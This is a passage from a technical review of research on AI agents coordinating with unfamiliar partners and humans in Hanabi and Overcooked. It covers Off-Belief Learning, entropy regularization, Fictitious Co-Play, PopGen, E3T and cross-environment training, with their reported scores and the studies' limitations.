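*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At every step, the agent chooses its best action assuming that a fixed policy π₀ produced all past moves and that both players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. In the simplest case, π₀ picks actions at random.

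Suppose the partner points out a green card. The agent interprets the hint as if a random player had given it for no particular reason, so it learns only that the card is green. The players can't develop a code in which "green" means "playable", because the receiver would never interpret the hint that way. The agent can still give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on the literal information.

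This also makes the solution unique. In self-play, the meaning of a signal depends on the policy that sends it, and the best policy depends on what signals mean, so training can settle on any of several consistent conventions. Here π₀ fixes the meaning in advance, so the best last move depends only on π₀, the best second-to-last move depends on the best last move, and so on back to the start. The proof makes the agent's choices slightly random, which settles ties.

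The researchers illustrated the difference with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents use the light, but about half use it to mean "cat" and half to mean "dog", so pairs of agents trained separately score either 10 or −10. Off-Belief Learning agents show Bob the animal and score 5 with any partner trained the same way.

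Off-Belief Learning can be repeated, with each new level interpreting past moves as if the previous level had made them. Level 2 can assume, for instance, that a partner tends to hint about useful cards. In Hanabi, level 1, which relies only on literal information, scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Level 4 scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, compared with 24.14 and 21.77 for Other-Play with the same network design. The gap was larger when each was paired with a model trained to imitate human games; level 4 scored 16.76 and Other-Play 8.55.

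A unique solution is not necessarily a good one. When players act simultaneously, the method has to treat them as moving in turn without seeing each other's choices. In the lever game, the second player would then assume the first had pulled a lever at random. Each of the nine levers would look slightly better than the tenth, so the pair would again match one time in nine.

### Self-play with more randomness

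Later work suggests that self-play may not need a new objective or a special way of reading moves. Reinforcement learning often includes an *entropy* bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing randomly so that it explores. The entropy of a choice is −Σ π(a) log π(a). It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A coefficient α weights the bonus.

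In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved that when the weight α on the entropy bonus is above some finite value, self-play reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. Roughly speaking, the ordinary self-play objective has a separate peak for each convention, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. The entropy bonus has a single peak, at completely random play, and giving it enough weight leaves the combined objective with a single peak too. Relabelling a solution by a symmetry of the game always gives another solution, so the policy at that single peak must be unchanged by relabelling.

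Such a policy may be too random to play well. After training, the agent therefore always takes the action it considers most likely.

The theorem applies to an idealized form of training, with a separate table entry for every possible history and exact, continuous updates. An earlier version also covered the noisy updates used in practice, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and now state that case as a conjecture. The bonus must reward each choice only for its own randomness. If agents also get credit for reaching situations where they can be random later, incompatible policies can remain no matter how large α is.

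The experiments used neural networks and a standard self-play algorithm. In two-player Hanabi with α at 0.01, agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With α at 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45, slightly above the previous cross-play record of 24.30, set by a variant of Off-Belief Learning. With three players, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28. In Overcooked, cross-play scores sometimes kept improving up to an α of 0.50, while earlier studies had used at most 0.1.

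This did not work in Yokai. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively. A version of the cat-and-dog game shows why this can happen. If showing Bob the animal reduces the reward by 8, the best policy without a code is still to show it, for a total of 2. But a Bob with a large entropy bonus often guesses wrong even after seeing the animal, so Alice learns to end the game for a reward of 1 instead. The lever game has the same problem. With a large enough bonus, both players pull all ten levers about equally often, so each of the nine levers worth 1 has a higher expected reward than the tenth.

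In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) got self-play to work in another way, by describing the game to the agent in words instead of the usual long string of bits and having a small language model process the descriptions. Their agents scored about as well in cross-play as in self-play. They argue that this is because two situations that differ only in colour have almost the same description, so the agent treats them similarly without being told about the symmetry. Agents that read the text but chose from a fixed list of actions did worse in cross-play, so the text descriptions were not the only cause.

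### Tests with models of human players

These results mostly concern AI partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025) built human proxies to make comparisons with human-like partners cheaper, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Behaviour cloning alone produced fragile players, which scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games with copies of themselves. The researchers therefore trained the clones further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices, which reduced the share of zero-score games to 0.1% or less. The final two-player proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in unseen games, a little less than the original clones.

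Other teams can test their agents with the proxies online but can't download them, which makes it harder to train an agent to exploit their quirks. The researchers also released 1,858 two-player games for training. The first two-player results were:

| Agent | Average score with human proxies |
|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Best response to a model cloned from the released games | 19.41 |
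| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| Cloned model from the released games | 2.12 |

Off-Belief Learning used no human data and still beat the best response to a model cloned from human play, the approach Carroll and colleagues had used in Overcooked. But that approach improves with more data. When the researchers trained the cloned model on all their human data, the best response to it scored 22.59. Other-Play's median score was 19, much higher than its average, which suggests that many of its games went well while others scored zero.

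The proxies come from players who follow the H-group conventions, a large set of strategies that hanab.live players have developed, so they may not represent casual players. Dizdarević and colleagues left testing the proxies with people to later work. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) included real players, from newcomers to experts, and compared agents trained with human data against human experts as partners. The agents were generally better partners than the experts for less experienced players, but the experts were clearly better partners for other experts. The groups were small, so these differences are uncertain.

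## Whether self-play itself is at fault: varied partners, states and kitchens

Self-play agents may cooperate badly with people for two reasons. They may have learned conventions that people don't share, or they may have encountered too few situations in training to respond well when a person does something unusual, such as leaving plates all over the kitchen. The second problem is less fundamental, because more varied training might fix it without any model of the human.

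Carroll and colleagues noted that the variety of states seen in training might alone explain why their human-aware agent did better, whether or not the cloned human it trained with resembled a person. The clone acted more randomly than a self-play agent, so it took its partner into a wider range of states. They thought this explanation unlikely. Population-based training should also have made agents more robust, yet agents trained that way still did much worse with the human proxy than with themselves. So did the planners, which can work out a plan from any state.

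The first reason is weak, because population-based training keeps copying its best agent, so its agents can end up similar. The second is stronger, since a planner doesn't fail just because a state is unfamiliar. The planner's results show that wrong expectations about a partner can ruin cooperation, but not that they were the main problem for the agents trained by reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost score. They wanted to train a single agent on arbitrary layouts, instead of one agent per layout. Such an agent might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use, and self-play might then be good enough.

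### Varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, looked for variety in the training partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different seed. They can settle on different conventions, such as which side to pass each other on.
2. Save each agent at three points: before any training, when it earns half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from useless to expert, at no extra training cost.
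3. Freeze the partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent as a best response to the whole set, with a partner drawn at random for each game. The partners can't adapt to the agent, so it must adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested the agent in five Overcooked kitchens with partners it had not trained with. It did better than a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, and an agent trained with a model that imitated human play. In a study where 114 people each played with all four kinds of agent, it scored significantly higher than the others, and people strongly preferred it. However, the agent trained with the imitation model was a modest baseline, because the researchers fitted that model to half of only five recorded games per kitchen, while the 2019 study had recorded about 16.

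The early versions of the partners were essential. With a human proxy, the full method averaged 10.6 soup deliveries per game, but only 4.7 when the agent had trained with the 32 finished experts alone. With untrained partners, the same change lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Training with many conventions was therefore not enough when every partner was an expert. Clumsy partners block the way and leave things in odd places, so this result fits the unfamiliar-states explanation at least as well as the conventions explanation.

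Every training partner came from self-play, so self-play can supply useful partners without human data. The study is still evidence against ordinary self-play, whose agents did worse with people.

### What a population leaves out

A population made this way contains only strategies that self-play finds. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so all the partners learn to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may reasonably make tomato soup, and the agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play then spoils the plan. More seeds would not help, because no self-play agent has a reason to choose tomatoes.

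In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to create partners. The model first describes distinct ways to play, such as specializing in carrying onions to the pot, and then writes a program for each. A second model observes each program's play and suggests corrections if it doesn't match the description. The researchers trained an agent with four such partners and tested it with four hand-written ones that each do only part of the job.

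They compared it with agents trained on other populations, including one from CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023). CoMeDi trains partners one at a time, rewarding each new partner for playing well with itself and penalizing it for playing well with the earlier partner it plays best with. A partner could avoid the penalty by deliberately failing with strangers. To discourage this, some training games start with the new partner paired with an earlier one, then switch to the new partner playing both roles, and only the reward after the switch counts.

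The table shows how often the trained agent did the missing part of the job, per game, with two of the test partners.

| Agent's training partners | Onions put in the pot, when the partner only plates and serves | Soups served, when the partner only fills and starts the pot |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 5.18 | 8.14 |
| CoMeDi | 12.83 | 1.91 |
| Finished self-play agents | 0.00 | 5.55 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 2.96 |

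The agents trained on the two self-play populations never put an onion in the pot, so the team earned nothing with a partner who waited for soup. Their training partners had mostly fetched the onions, so the agents had rarely needed to. The PopGen agent both added onions and served soup. It had the highest average reward over the four test partners, 121 against 86 for CoMeDi, though the results varied enough between runs that the ranking of those two is uncertain. CoMeDi's agent did better than PopGen's with partners who served.

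This is a harsh test of Fictitious Co-Play. Teiletche and colleagues used 4 self-play runs instead of 32, and none of the 20 self-play policies they examined ever served a soup when paired with itself, which makes such policies a poor basis for a population of partners.

A simpler task in the same study isolates the effect of population size. Two players must meet at any one of four equivalent landmarks. Populations of four self-play agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one population all four agents chose the same landmark. Four independent random choices would cover about 2.7 on average, although Teiletche and colleagues describe the result as a collapse. If agents from 32 seeds chose at random, the chance that they would miss at least one landmark would be less than one in a thousand. A larger population can therefore fix this kind of gap, but not the one in the tomato example.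 The study did not include people, so it doesn't show how often human partners leave the agent a job it never learned.

### Varied states

If unfamiliar states are the main problem, self-play should improve when the agent sees a wider range of states in training, even if it only trains with itself. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *OvercookedV2*.

They first illustrated the problem with a variant of the cat-and-dog guessing game in which Alice presses one of several buttons, lighting an odd-numbered or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal. Bob can always name the animal by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the players don't need a convention about which button to press. Self-play agents still failed with unfamiliar partners, because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed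 buttons at random got every answer right with every partner.

In Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play and changed only the starting states of the training games. They let every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth state from those games, and started more self-play games from the saved states. They repeated this ten times, keeping total training the same as for ordinary self-play. No two agents trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention. The table gives cross-play scores, with the gap between self-play and cross-play in brackets.

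| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from varied states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 (2) | 255 (4) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 (0) | 276 (1) |
| Forced Coordination | 138 (61) | 193 (8) |
| Counter Circuit | 59 (104) | 140 (44) |
| Coordination Ring | 96 (118) | 198 (71) |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage, meaning too narrow a range of situations in training, causes most of the failures in Overcooked. They therefore consider the original game a poor test of zero-shot coordination. The results for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit support this view. The result for Coordination Ring is less clear, because cross-play scores doubled but well over half of the gap remained. Agents can circulate in either direction in that layout, so some of the remaining gap may come from real differences in convention.

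People's conventions also differ. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh checked whether their agent did well in Overcooked because it found one human-like convention or because it covered more situations. The convention that ordinary self-play finds worked well in half of the situations specific to some convention, but the agent needed other conventions for the rest. They attribute its success with people to knowing several human-like conventions and to coping better with departures from them.

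In the state experiment, the new starting points came from games between the same ten agents that were later tested together, so separate designers could not use the procedure before their agents met. The experiment identifies a cause of failure between AI agents, but it did not test whether the procedure helps agents work with people.

The difference matters in Cramped Room, where ordinary self-play agents had almost no gap. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents from the 2019 study in that kitchen, the agents often got stuck. If the person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. The human-aware agent had this problem too. The comparison is indirect because the agents in the table were newly trained. But when all the agents play in much the same way, cross-play never takes them into the situations that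 a person creates, so it can miss these failures.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, widen the range of states by making the training partner partly random. Their method, E3T, is a form of self-play in which the partner follows

π_p = επ_r + (1 − ε)π_e,

where π_e is the agent's own current policy, π_r chooses actions uniformly at random, and ε sets the share of randomness. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next action from recent moves, and uses the prediction to choose its own.

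Yan and colleagues proved that training with this partner can lower the agent's score with its original self by at most 4αε/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount on later rewards. This bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and no negative rewards, it is lower than the highest possible score only if ε is below about 0.0025, and experiments have used values around 0.5. The practical results are better evidence, since E3T matched or beat population methods in Overcooked with much less computation. One of those methods took more than 15 hours to train an agent for a single kitchen, while ordinary self-play took less than an hour.

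### Kitchens that require communication

In the original Overcooked, both players see everything, so neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to change that. Players see only their surroundings, the kitchen has several possible recipes, and only one player can see which recipe to cook. The new layouts are of three kinds:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed player can press a button that shows the recipe to the other player, at a small cost in points. Self-play agents avoid the cost by inventing a code, for instance putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter.
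- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the players learn whether each delivery was correct. They have to work out a code by trial and error during the game, so no policy that ignores what has happened so far can succeed with strangers.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed player can show the recipe by putting the first ingredient in the pot, and the other must understand what that means.

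Each kind has a simple and a harder version. Self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 195 with their own training partners. Cross-play scores were much lower, and some were negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

| Layout | Self-play | Varied states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
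| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Varied states helped a great deal only in the simple Demo Cook layout, where the partner's actions already reveal the recipe. Other-Play, which here treated the ingredients as interchangeable, improved on self-play in all six layouts but stayed near zero in the first four. It prevents the agents from using a code based on particular ingredients but doesn't give them another way to communicate. Fictitious Co-Play scored highest in those four layouts, but still low, perhaps partly because its population was small. Gessler and colleagues expect Off-Belief Learning to do well in layouts with a button, because the button's meaning doesn't depend on a convention, but they did not test it.

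More experience of varied states therefore works as a remedy for self-play when the agents can already see what they need to know, but when one player has private information, the agents must also agree on what their signals mean.

### Varied kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran something close to the experiment that Carroll and colleagues wanted. Their program starts with the walls of one of the five original layouts, places the onions, plates, pots and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It leaves at least one usable set of equipment within reach, and it can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. One agent trains by self-play across these kitchens without seeing the five originals.

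J_m(π, π′) is the expected reward when policies π and π′ play together in kitchen m. A population method keeps m fixed and maximizes the average of J_m(π, π′) over different partners π′. Cross-Environment Cooperation maximizes the average of J_m(π, π) over different kitchens. The agent's partner is always itself, but a habit such as "go clockwise and use the top pot" is of little use when the pots and counters are in different places from one kitchen to the next.

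In Counter Circuit, one ordinary self-play agent always circulated clockwise and another counterclockwise, and they struggled to work together. An agent trained on many kitchens could work with either. It spent most of its time near the pots, ingredients and serving counter, while the ordinary agents followed fixed routes. Agents without memory of earlier moves failed to learn, so part of the benefit of training on many kitchens may come from learning to adjust during a game, in addition to seeing more states.

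Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, to play short games with several kinds of agent. The agent trained on varied kitchens had not trained in the test kitchen, but it scored higher than the ordinary self-play agent and significantly higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent (p < 0.001), both of which had. E3T, which had also trained there, scored higher still.

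The agents ranked differently in people's ratings. After each game, participants answered seven questions, including how well the agent adapted, how frustrating it was and how much they enjoyed playing with it. The agents trained on varied kitchens received better ratings overall than E3T, and the difference was significant for a version given some extra self-play in the test kitchen (p < 0.01). They also bumped into people less than any other agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents tended to get out of the way and go along with the person's plan, even when the plan was slow, which would please the person but lower the team's score.

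The Cross-Environment Cooperation result is the most direct evidence against the view that self-play is insufficient, because the method used the same learning algorithm, network and number of training steps as ordinary self-play and differed only in the training kitchens. But the evidence covers only two kitchens, both fully visible to both players, so it does not show that the method would solve the communication problems in OvercookedV2.

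### Varied kitchens and partners

Jha and colleagues also tried adding E3T's random partner to their varied kitchens. In the five original layouts, the average cross-play score fell from 131 to 28. They think the combination made training too noisy and would need larger networks and more time.

Patrick Zhang and colleagues combine the two kinds of variety in Cross-Environment Co-Play. They first train several self-play agents across generated kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. They then freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, again across many kitchens. The new agent must also predict the next state of the game. Since that state depends partly on what the partner does, the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict well.

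A foraging task showed why varied environments might not be enough. Two players must reach the same one of two goals and stay there, and the goals move from game to game. Agents trained by self-play across many goal positions did well with new positions, but their scores dropped with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained by Cross-Environment Co-Play. Moving the goals doesn't remove every convention. For example, "always go to the goal on the left" works for almost any goal positions, but only if the partner follows it too.

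In Overcooked, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and Cross-Environment Cooperation. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

The agent also appeared to judge how skilled its partner was. From its internal activity, the researchers could estimate whether an AI partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and the estimates became more accurate as a game went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, apparently expecting the partner to finish the other pot. With a weak partner, it went to the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would cook. With people, these skill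 estimates loosely matched how much experience they reported.

The new method's partners were not unusually varied. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same state, they scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's partners, while CoMeDi's scored 0.43. The new agent's advantage over Cross-Environment Cooperation can't be credited to its partners alone, because the agent also learned to predict the next state, and removing that part lowered its cross-play scores. The study with people did not include E3T, which had scored higher than Cross-Environment Cooperation in the earlier study, so it is unknown whether the new method would beat E3T.
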